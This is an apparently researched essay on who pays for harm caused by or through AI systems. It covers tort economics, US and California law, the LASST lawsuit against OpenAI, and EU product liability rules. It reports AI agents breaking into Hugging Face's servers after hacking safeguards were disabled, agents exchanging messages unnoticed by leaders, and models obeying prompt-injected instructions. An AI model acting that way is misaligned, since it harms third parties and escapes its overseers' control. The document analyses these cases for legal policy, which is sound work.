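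### What counts as carelessness?

Liability for negligence depends on whether a party took enough care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost it less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998), his opinion was the first to use explicit cost-benefit analysis in assigning liability for an accident.

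A court that applies the Hand test to one party at a time can hold too many parties liable. For example, if retraining costs a developer $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, and a filter costs each of 50 deployers $0.1 million and prevents $0.2 million, then under the test the developer is negligent for not retraining and every deployer is negligent for not buying a filter. Yet the filters would be unnecessary if the developer retrained. The court therefore has to ask what a precaution would add once the other party has done its part. It also has to start from the cheapest combination of precautions, because retraining would add nothing if every deployer already had a filter.

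### Negligence or strict liability?

Under strict liability, the party that causes harm pays for it however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it fell short of a standard set by the court. Shavell explains that when only one party can reduce the risk, both rules produce the same care if the court sets the right standard. In the earlier worked example, the ideal spending was $3.2 million, which left an expected loss of $2 million. A strictly liable developer bears both the spending and the loss, so it spends the ideal amount. Under negligence, a developer that spends $3.2 million owes nothing for the harm, while one that spends less risks paying for the whole loss. The developer therefore spends $3.2 million under either rule, but under negligence the victims bear the remaining $2 million expected loss.

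A court applying negligence has to know how much care the party should have taken and how much it took. Shavell points out that parties neglect precautions a court can't observe, because the court can't include them in its standard. This is a serious problem for AI because outsiders see little of how a developer trains and tests a model. If a court could observe only enough to require $1 million of care, the developer would stop there and the expected harm would be about $6.1 million. Under strict liability, the court has to establish only the harm and who caused it, though even that can be difficult when messages have leaked or the model is unidentified.

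When victims can also take care, strict liability needs an exception, usually one that denies or reduces compensation for careless victims. Otherwise a fully compensated victim has no reason to be careful, which is why the reimbursed firm in Choi's model spent nothing on defence. Negligence needs no such exception, because victims expect the other party to take enough care to escape liability, and so expect to bear any loss themselves. In theory, negligence and strict liability with that exception both lead each side to take the right amount of care. This reasoning fits a deployer whose own agent is hijacked better than a pensioner who gets a call in her grandson's voice, because she can do much less to protect herself.

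Negligence and strict liability differ most in how much of the risky activity takes place. Suppose proper care costs $1 for each job an agent does, and the remaining harm to strangers averages $2 a job. Under negligence, a careful supplier pays only the $1, so the agent will do jobs that are worth $1.50 to the customer even though their total cost, including harm to strangers, is $3. Under strict liability, the supplier also pays for the harm and has to charge $3, so customers ask only for jobs worth at least that much. Courts applying negligence could in principle limit the number of jobs too, but they would struggle to work out the right number.

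No liability rule based only on how careful people were can give both sides the right incentive to limit their activity. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, but damages paid by one side reduce the other's loss. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. For harm to strangers, this favours strict liability, because it makes more sense to discourage the use of risky agents than to discourage people from reading email or answering the phone.

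*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules without considering the cost of running the legal system, the burden of risk or the fairness of the result. In a later survey, Shavell finds that neither rule clearly has lower legal costs. Strict liability brings more claims, but each negligence claim is likely to cost more because the parties have to argue about whether enough care was taken.

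Neither rule works if victims don't sue. In one of Shavell's examples, a victim will lose $100 unless the other party spends $1 on care, which would cut the chance of the loss to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, so she won't sue, and the other party doesn't spend the $1. If she were certain to sue, the other party would take care, and the total expected cost, including legal costs, would fall from $100 to $4. The owner of a leaked mailbox may also find that suing would cost more than the loss.

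### When the price moves the cost

Whether the developer or the deployers are liable matters less than the 50-deployer example suggests, because they can bargain. If the deployers are liable, they would do better to pay the developer $40,000 each to retrain the model than to buy filters at $100,000. If the developer is liable, it will retrain the model and can add $40,000 to each deployer's fees. Either way, the developer retrains the model and each deployer pays $40,000, as Coase's argument predicts. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the split between developer and deployer as mostly a matter for contracts, for a similar reason.

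The bargain works only if the deployers know whether the developer has retrained the model and don't wait for one another to pay. Standard contracts can also misplace liability. If a law made the developer compensate strangers, an indemnity like those described earlier could pass the bill to a small travel agency that can't retrain the model.

Third parties aren't part of the companies' bargain. If neither company is liable to them, neither bears the $10 million of expected harm, and the companies have no reason to bargain over preventing it. Shavell makes the same distinction between strangers and customers. Customers who can judge each firm's risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which can induce firms to take care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk in the industry, a firm gains nothing by being safer than average and takes no care unless the law makes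 it liable. Strangers don't affect the price in either case. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) reaches a similar result, that the supplier of an agent working inside users' online accounts invests too little in safety if some of the harm falls on the platform or third parties.

### A supply chain that shares what it knows

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing firms, with travel agencies as his example. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then negotiates its fee, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. The developer's training helps every firm, while a firm's training helps only itself but suits its product better. A firm's cost per unit sold is

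c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the developer's safety data and k is the firm's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's data transfers to the firm's work, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. Safety training can reduce the part of the cost that depends on b but not the part in a. In the basic model only the firms pay for accidents.

The developer invests anyway, because a safer model lets it charge more. Each firm has a target level of safety and adds only what is still needed to reach it after the developer's investment. With enough firms, the developer may make the entire investment in safety, much as in the example with 50 deployers.

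Competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each firm's gain comes from its rivals. The developer may spend too little, because it invests before negotiating its fees and then captures only part of the value. If firms pay by subscription, ρ is 1/2, and the developer captures half the value, it collects about a quarter of the ideal amount of data, as long as the firms are still adding their own. The firms then make up the difference, so the product is just as safe but more expensive.

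Tsoy then makes the developer liable. If this only divides existing liability differently, safety spending and profits stay the same, because the developer passes its share on through higher fees. If the liability is new, as it would be for harm to strangers who previously received no compensation, it encourages safety spending by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the whole business less profitable.

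Which effect is larger depends on how much of the new liability the companies can avoid. The firms' target rises with (1 − a − w)·b, where w is the cost of running the model. Suppose 1 − a − w is 0.8 and b is 0.01, so the product is 0.008. New liability that adds 0.01 to b and 0.1 to a raises the product to 0.014, so safety spending rises. If the liability adds only 0.001 to b and 0.2 to a, the product falls to 0.0066, and safety spending falls too. Making developers pay for attacks that nobody knows how to stop could therefore reduce spending on the attacks they can stop. The added liability would also shrink the business, which may be desirable if the harm to strangers is large.

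The claim that dividing liability changes nothing depends on a strong assumption. Tsoy assumes that a liable developer negotiates each firm's safety spending together with the fee, which is hard to do if the developer can't see its deployers' permissions.

### Buyers who can't see what they are getting

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that the buyer knows much less. An expert, such as a doctor, asks an AI system whether to take a risky action that could harm a client. When the system hallucinates, its advice is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the advice, which catches only some hallucinations. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the expert can't see whether it has done so.

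If the operator (here the expert) is liable, she checks the system's advice whenever checking is worthwhile and takes the risky action only when the benefits justify it. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it owes no damages and can't charge more for accuracy that its customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert follows any favourable advice without checking it when her reputation isn't much at stake. If her reputation is more at stake, she may avoid a useful system altogether because she knows she won't bother to check its advice.

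De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be the better rule only if it gets the operator to check. In their numerical illustration, the risky action is worth 4 to the expert and, before she takes any advice, has a 30% chance of causing a harm of 20. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Operator liability is then better when the system's initial reliability is between about 14% and 65%. Above that, developer liability is better, even though a liable operator would keep checking until reliability reached about 89%. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves.

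Better checking can also make the developer less careful. When the expert catches 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer gains only a fifth as much from preventing one as it would if the expert caught none.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the operator checked. This rule leads to too much checking, some of it for show. If a court can verify that the operator checked but not what she found, she may check only to shift liability to the developer, then go ahead whatever she finds. Similarly, a user who approves forty requests a day without reading them would leave a record that looks like checking.

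Tsoy finds that dividing liability differently changes nothing, while De Chiara and colleagues find that it changes a great deal. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what buyers know. Tsoy's firms know how much the developer has invested before they negotiate the fee. De Chiara and colleagues' expert normally can't see the system's accuracy, but when they let the expert see it, operator liability gives the ideal result. A bank that tests a model before each renewal is closer to Tsoy's firms, and a small travel agency is closer to the expert who can't see the accuracy. Reliable public tests of how often models follow hidden instructions would therefore make it matter less which party is liable.

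### How attacks differ from errors

Both papers are about errors, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Unlike a hallucination, an attack can be aimed at the weakest defence. If a model obeys one hidden instruction in 100, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of success. If the model were ten times as resistant, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for the same chance, which may not matter if each attempt costs almost nothing. A rate of improvement measured on ordinary errors could therefore badly overstate how much more safety training would help against attacks.

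Attackers also disguise what they do. In De Chiara and colleagues' illustration, checking is never worth its cost if it catches fewer than about 11% of bad outputs, so the case for operator liability disappears below that rate. Agents are also harder to check. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring will work well for systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret.

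These differences favour developer liability, but the model leaves out that a deployer can also limit an agent's permissions. Doing so reduces the damage even when nobody spots the disguise and the attack succeeds, which is a strong reason to keep some liability with deployers.

Attackers can also switch to a less well defended deployer, which Tsoy's model leaves out. Making only deployers liable could therefore encourage spending that mostly shifts attacks from one deployer to another, whereas fixing the AI model protects all its deployers at once.

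Shavell's comparison of strict liability and negligence applies better here, since it requires only that more care makes harm less likely. But the Hand test becomes harder to apply, because the probability of harm depends on what criminals have recently learned. After a successful attack, a court may overestimate how predictable it was.

### Who should pay the stranger?

The best argument for developer liability is that only the developer can change the model, and one repair protects everyone who uses it. The developer also sees attacks on many customers, while each deployer sees only its own. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against developer liability in a critique of a US Senate bill. The bill would hold AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers took reasonable precautions. Cato argues that a brokerage with its own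 compliance team can prevent violations more cheaply than a developer that has to anticipate every possible use. It also expects people to sue the developer because it is rich, even when someone else was directly responsible. Cato concedes that having one clearly liable party could lower legal costs.

The argument about expertise is convincing for securities law, where the brokerage knows the rules and what it is trying to do. It is much weaker for a model that follows hidden text the same way for every customer. The worry about rich defendants applies in both cases.

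One advantage of holding the deployer liable is that the victim can often identify it, since its name is on the invoice or the website. The deployer also decides what the agent may do. Liability should lead deployers to demand safer models, but a small deployer has little bargaining power and may not be able to tell whether the model it gets is safer. In many of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, the same company supplied and deployed the model, so there was no need to choose which of the two roles should carry liability.

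Joint and several liability lets the victim collect everything she is owed from either defendant, which can then claim a contribution from the other. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, one defendant is 1% at fault, and the other is 98% at fault. She can collect $99,000 from the first defendant alone. If each defendant owed only its own share, the first would owe $1,000, and she would have to pursue the other for the rest.

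Joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover her full loss from either company, suits AI because the companies know far more than she does about what went wrong and can argue about it after she has been paid. But it is harsh on a company that was barely at fault if the other can't pay its contribution. Sharing the loss also weakens incentives if both companies are strictly liable for fixed shares, as in the harm-share model. Sharing it according to fault works better, because a company that is careless while the other is careful bears the whole loss.

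Juries may not divide fault as the theory assumes. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in two of four AI cases, one of which was a fake kidnapping that used a voice cloned from online videos. At first, 36% of the jurors put some of the blame on the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the measure. The jurors decided alone and online, without deliberating as a real jury would.

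If a court shifts ten percentage points of blame to a victim who lost $100,000, she may receive $10,000 less in compensation. The researchers suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. That would protect the victim when the court shifts blame to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts blame to her, because the court subtracts her own share first.

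The last proposal is to protect developers when a user deliberately misuses the model. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a user intentionally gets around reasonable safeguards, a court can treat this as an unforeseeable act for which the developer isn't liable, though the defence isn't absolute. The best argument for such protection is that developers who had to pay for every crime committed with their models might refuse many lawful requests.

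Complete immunity would go too far, because it would remove the developer's legal reason to maintain safeguards against jailbreaks. Companies that pay people to find jailbreaks can also foresee them. A developer that switched off the fraud filter described earlier would clearly fail the Hand test. Protecting only developers that maintain reasonable safeguards would preserve the incentive to maintain them, but this is a form of negligence rule, so strangers would still bear any harm the safeguards don't prevent.

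## What does the law now make each party pay?

No general American statute determines who pays when someone attacks an AI system, or when an AI system attacks someone. Courts instead apply tort law, which covers harm between people who may have no contract with each other. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes tort liability as applying by default unless a law removes it, and no law removes it for software as a whole. A victim who has no contract with the company usually has to sue for negligence, and she may lose before the court considers how careful the company was. The European Union is extending strict liability to defective software from December 9, 2026, but only for some victims and some kinds of harm.

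### What a stranger has to prove in the United States

The California Legislature's bill analysis *AB 316* lists the elements of negligence that a victim must prove: the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, the breach was both the actual and the "proximate" cause of her injury, and she suffered damage. A proximate cause is one the law considers close enough to the harm, which mostly means that the harm was foreseeable. Other states use much the same list. The Hand test concerns only the breach, and three doctrines can defeat a stranger's claim on the other elements.

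American law generally doesn't require a company to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. In 2003, for example, the Supreme Court of South Carolina ruled that banks owed no duty to a man whose name an impostor had used to get credit cards, because he wasn't their customer. But Lawfare points out that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose body or property its activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. The phrase "no duty to strangers", which lawyers sometimes use as shorthand, therefore overstates the rule.

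A developer's liability therefore depends a lot on whether a court thinks it created a danger or only failed to stop one that someone else created. In Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI would have more trouble making that argument about agents it was running itself.

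A criminal's act can also break the chain of causation, so that the law treats the criminal alone as the cause. To decide whether it does, most courts ask whether the company could have foreseen the crime. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expects courts to disagree about this for AI, and notes that misuse can become foreseeable from one year to the next. Developers are speeding up that change by publishing reports of the misuse they catch. Anthropic has reported on spies and extortionists, so it could hardly argue that the next such case was unforeseeable.

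The economic loss rule may exclude the most victims. A person who loses only money, without injury or property damage, usually can't recover it in a negligence suit. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes in 2015, local shops lost much of their trade. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the shops had no negligence claim. Judges worry that without the rule, one careless act could make someone liable to an unlimited number of people. But the pensioner deceived by a cloned voice loses only money, as do strangers who pay an agent's fraudulent invoices.

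This could greatly weaken a developer's incentive to take care. Suppose a court is equally likely to decide for either side on duty, causation and economic loss, and the three decisions are independent. A victim who can prove carelessness then wins one time in eight. In the earlier worked example, proper care cost $3.2 million, and a developer that spent nothing caused $10 million of expected harm. If every victim sued, the careless developer would expect to pay $1.25 million in damages, so carelessness would save it almost $2 million. Legal fees and bad publicity would reduce that saving, while the many victims who never sue would increase it.

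In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should lower two of these barriers. The first proposal is to extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The second is to let a victim take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model did something closely resembling a crime. That would help victims who can't find out how a developer trained and tested its model.

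Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because AI benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose releasing a model earns its developer $10 million and gives outsiders $30 million in benefits, but does $20 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Society would gain $20 million overall. A strictly liable developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it wouldn't. Under negligence, a careful developer would release it, and the people harmed would get nothing. The example is a good answer to Shavell's argument that strict liability properly discourages risky activity, provided the benefits to outsiders are that large.

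Ramakrishnan also warns that liability gives developers a reason not to look for harm. Suppose a developer's agents have done $10 million of damage, and the victims will discover a tenth of it on their own. If the developer doesn't investigate, it faces claims of $1 million. If it searches its records and tells every victim, it faces claims of $10 million. Anthropic did search, and told organisations that hadn't noticed its models breaking in, but stronger liability would have made that decision more expensive.

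### What the federal hacking law leaves out

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, makes hacking a crime and lets victims sue the hacker. Victims can recover the costs of investigating the break-in, restoring their systems and losing business during an interruption, so the economic loss rule isn't the obstacle it is in negligence cases. A business typically has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and it has two years to sue.

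But the law is aimed at the person who broke in, and it expressly bars suits under it for the negligent design or manufacture of software. If a criminal hijacks an agent because its developer trained it badly, the victim can use this law to sue the criminal but not the developer. The victim could still sue the developer for negligence, with all the obstacles that claim faces.

Liability under the Act also depends on the hacker's state of mind. Several of its offences require someone to access a computer intentionally, and another requires them to knowingly transmit harmful code and intentionally cause damage. Even if an AI agent pursues a break-in deliberately, that doesn't establish what anyone at the company intended. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to its developer. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor,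 thought prosecutors have laws they could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. No court appears to have settled the question.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule is in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and is usually called by its bill number, AB 316.

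The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared before the vote, found no defendant who had used this defence successfully. As an example of an attempt, it cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including fees.

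Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also stop defendants from presenting ordinary evidence about what an AI system did. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify what it permits, as the California Legislature's *AB 316* records. The final law lets defendants raise any other defence, including that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and present evidence that another person or company was at fault.

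The victim still has to prove every element of her claim, including duty, and the law doesn't help her get past the economic loss rule. It also helps her little in a typical prompt injection, because the developer can still blame the attacker who wrote the hidden text or the deployer who gave the agent too much access. The law matters more when agents do harm without an attacker, as they did to Hugging Face.

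The law also applies to users and deployers. If a hijacked agent sends strangers fraudulent invoices from its owner's account, the owner can't defend against their lawsuit by saying the agent acted on its own. She can still argue that she took reasonable care and couldn't have foreseen the attack.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) observes that the California law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the user's requests and the agent's actions to find where the agent departed from the job. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but arguably not to commit him to a payment of that size. The method is sensible if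 the log exists and both sides can see it, but the agent's supplier often controls the log.

California's law bars defendants from blaming the AI but lets them blame other people, so jurors may shift blame to the user or the victim, as Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did. A judge could reduce this risk by telling jurors to consider whether the developer should have prevented what the AI did.

### LASST v. OpenAI

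The first prominent test of the California law began on September 29, 2026, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's report that the lawsuit seems to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

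LASST, the advocacy group suing OpenAI, isn't the group whose computers OpenAI's agents broke into. Hugging Face isn't a party to the case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group sued because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing, for what he called "structural reasons", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It alleges that the company knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused its agents to do so, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". That law gives the right to sue to the owner of the computers or data, so LASST brings its case under the state's Unfair Competition Law. This second law lets a private plaintiff challenge unlawful business practices if it has lost money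 or property because of them.

LASST says its staff lost dozens of hours of work on other projects because they were briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach. That may be enough of an injury to sue over, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue under the same law after its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI can reply that explaining AI incidents to the public is LASST's ordinary work.

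Knowledge may be harder to prove. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but it doesn't establish that anybody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff or officers either knew or were wilfully blind, meaning they deliberately avoided finding out. LASST stresses that OpenAI had switched off safeguards against hacking and given the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

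The dates give LASST some support. LASST says OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7, three days before the break-in began. But the leaders who handled that problem reportedly didn't realise that the agents had been exchanging messages. If a court believes this, OpenAI looks careless, which isn't enough under a law that requires knowledge.

LASST doesn't ask for damages, which private plaintiffs can't get under the Unfair Competition Law. It wants its legal fees and a court order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. Whitmer hopes the order would make developers change how they build and test AI. It would largely repeat an existing ban, and the word "knowingly" would cause the same difficulty. But OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it broke the order, and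 after losing such a case it would struggle to argue that another break-in was unexpected.

OpenAI says the breach was serious and that it has responded, but it calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling on whether LASST can sue or whether OpenAI broke the law.

Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face will bear its clean-up costs, because an order about future conduct doesn't compensate for past losses. Hugging Face could itself sue for damages under the state hacking law, or for negligence. Negligence wouldn't require proof of knowledge, and no outside criminal broke the chain of causation. But OpenAI could point to Hugging Face's leaked credentials and software flaws, and argue that most of the loss was purely economic. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* suggests why OpenAI might resist even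 a voluntary payment, which would set a price for a kind of accident likely to happen again.

### Investigations and bills

Government lawyers don't face all of these obstacles. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially to parents. Much of the harm it describes involves suicide, violence, delusions and bad medical advice, not attacks.

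A state that sues OpenAI over deceptive advertising doesn't have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim, which makes these cases easier to bring. But the theory fits customers better than third parties, because a hacked company didn't rely on OpenAI's advertising. The states also mention rogue agents and the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That claim comes closest to protecting third parties.

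Florida, which had sued in June, asked the court on September 28 to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight. The other investigations began or became public around the same time. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have harmed consumers, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on October 1 about cybersecurity incidents and risks. 정 (2026), *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*, a Korean summary of New York Times reporting, describes both. Any penalties would give developers a reason to take more care, but victims wouldn't necessarily receive the money.

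At a Senate hearing on September 30, senators from both parties argued for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They said liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley had introduced the AI LEAD Act a year earlier, but it has not become law. The bill would let people sue developers under federal law for defective designs and inadequate warnings, and would make deployers liable if they misuse a system and harm someone. Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies* explains that individuals, groups of victims, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases under the bill.

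Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also favours liability. Uren (2026) reports in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* that Bessent testified on September 15 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make developers liable for what they build. Bessent complained that AI companies were instead asking for liability shields, or for antitrust exemptions so that they could coordinate on safety. Unlike a liability shield, an antitrust exemption would let developers agree to slow down together, and they could still owe their victims compensation.

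A federal law could also take away rights that victims have under state law. The AI LEAD Act would do this only where a state's law conflicts with it, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Trump administration wants a single national standard and has set out to challenge state AI laws it considers inconsistent with federal policy, according to Legis1. But a president can't abolish state tort law by executive order, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a general law displacing it for AI.

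Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an older federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, might still block some claims. AI companies have relied on it in lawsuits about chatbots, and have also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. Neither argument fits an agent that breaks into a server, though courts have not yet decided how broadly either applies. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

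### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Lawyers argued for years about whether the old directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one explicitly covers it, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

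A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, so a security flaw can be a defect. Manufacturers also remain responsible for flaws that appear after the sale if they could have fixed them with an update. Separate rules, including the Cyber Resilience Act, require such updates in advance.

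Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm. A developer whose defective model follows an attacker's hidden instructions therefore can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker. It also can't exclude or cap this liability through its terms of service, which is how American developers limit their liability for contract claims.

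Claimants can prove their case more easily than in an American negligence suit. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

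Both the developer and the deployer may have to pay. A travel agency that sells an assistant under its own name can count as the manufacturer, and the developer can be liable for the model as a defective component. They are jointly and severally liable to the victim.

Courts will still have to decide how safe people are entitled to expect an AI system to be. Nobody knows how to prevent every prompt injection, so a developer could argue that a model which sometimes obeys hidden text is as safe as anyone can reasonably expect. The answer may depend on what the agent can do, since people might accept that risk in a program that summarises recipes but not in one that controls a wheelchair. Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with existing scientific knowledge, though member states may limit this defence. It looks weak for prompt injection, which has been public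 knowledge for years.

The directive's larger limitation is that only individuals, not companies, can claim for their own losses. They can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work.

| What a hijacked assistant does | Covered by the directive? |
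|---|---|
| Disables a medical device and injures a patient | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if recovering or losing them has a cost |
| Sends a customer's $1,000 to a swindler | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Forwards a year of private messages | No, because a leak isn't destruction or corruption of data |
| Breaks into another company's servers | No, because the victim is a company |

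So the directive fits injuries from machines better than the losses that AI attacks have mostly caused so far. Victims of leaks can also seek compensation under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, if a company's violation of that law harmed them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a hacked company must prove its security was adequate, though the hack alone doesn't prove it was inadequate. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear that leaked data will be misused can count as harm.

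Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the product liability rules into their own laws. If a country is late, a victim may have to rely on its old rules, because she generally can't use an EU directive directly against a private company. She could perhaps seek compensation from the government for the delay. The new rules also cover only products that reach the market after that date. A substantial later modification can bring an older product under them, which could matter for models that developers keep updating.

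### What Europe left to national law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims the product rules don't cover. It would have helped people and companies sue under national laws that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did.

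A European company in Hugging Face's position therefore has to rely on contract or national fault rules, without those aids to proof. The result could differ by country. German law, for example, generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while French law doesn't distinguish that kind of loss from other harm.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

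That case concerned errors, so it doesn't establish that Google would be liable if a criminal planted text on a website to make a summary defame someone. The reasoning might still apply, since Google would have composed and published the false statement, but Google could argue more strongly that somebody else caused it. The ruling may also be overturned on appeal.

Schneier, a security expert, estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower. Even so, a company making errors on this scale has a strong incentive to reduce them if it has to pay for even a small fraction of them.

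The table lists the main routes to compensation as of December 2026, just before the new European product rules take effect. Every victim can also sue the attacker, if the attacker can be found and is able to pay.

| Victim | Main legal route | What usually stays uncompensated |
|---|---|---|
| Developer whose model someone copies or steals | Contract, trade secret or hacking claims against the copier | Most of the loss, if the copier is abroad or unknown |
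| Deployer | Contract claim against the developer | Losses above the contract's cap, and most lost profits |
| User in the United States | Bank or card refund rules; a contract claim against the supplier | Payments the law presumes she authorised; most harm from leaked messages |
| User in the EU | Product liability for injury, private property and data; GDPR for leaks | Stolen money, unless payment or contract law returns it |
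| Individual stranger in the United States | Negligence | Purely financial loss; harm that occurs despite reasonable care |
| Individual stranger in the EU | Product liability; GDPR; national fault rules | Stolen money, in countries that exclude purely financial loss |
| Company with no contract, in the United States | Negligence; federal or state hacking law | Clean-up costs, if nobody acted knowingly and the economic loss rule applies |
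| Company with no contract, in the EU | National fault rules | Losses where it can't prove fault, or where national law excludes purely financial loss |

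## What can regulation and insurance do where liability falls short?

Where the courts give companies little reason to take care, a government can instead tell those companies in advance which precautions to take.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm could pay for the damage, whether victims are likely to sue, and which system costs less to run. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because each company can find its own cheapest precaution. It works badly when companies can't pay or don't expect to be sued. Liability also costs nothing to run until somebody is hurt, whereas regulators have to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones.

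The entries below are judgements about how three kinds of AI harm do on these tests.

| Test | Small losses spread over many users | Attacks nobody can trace | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
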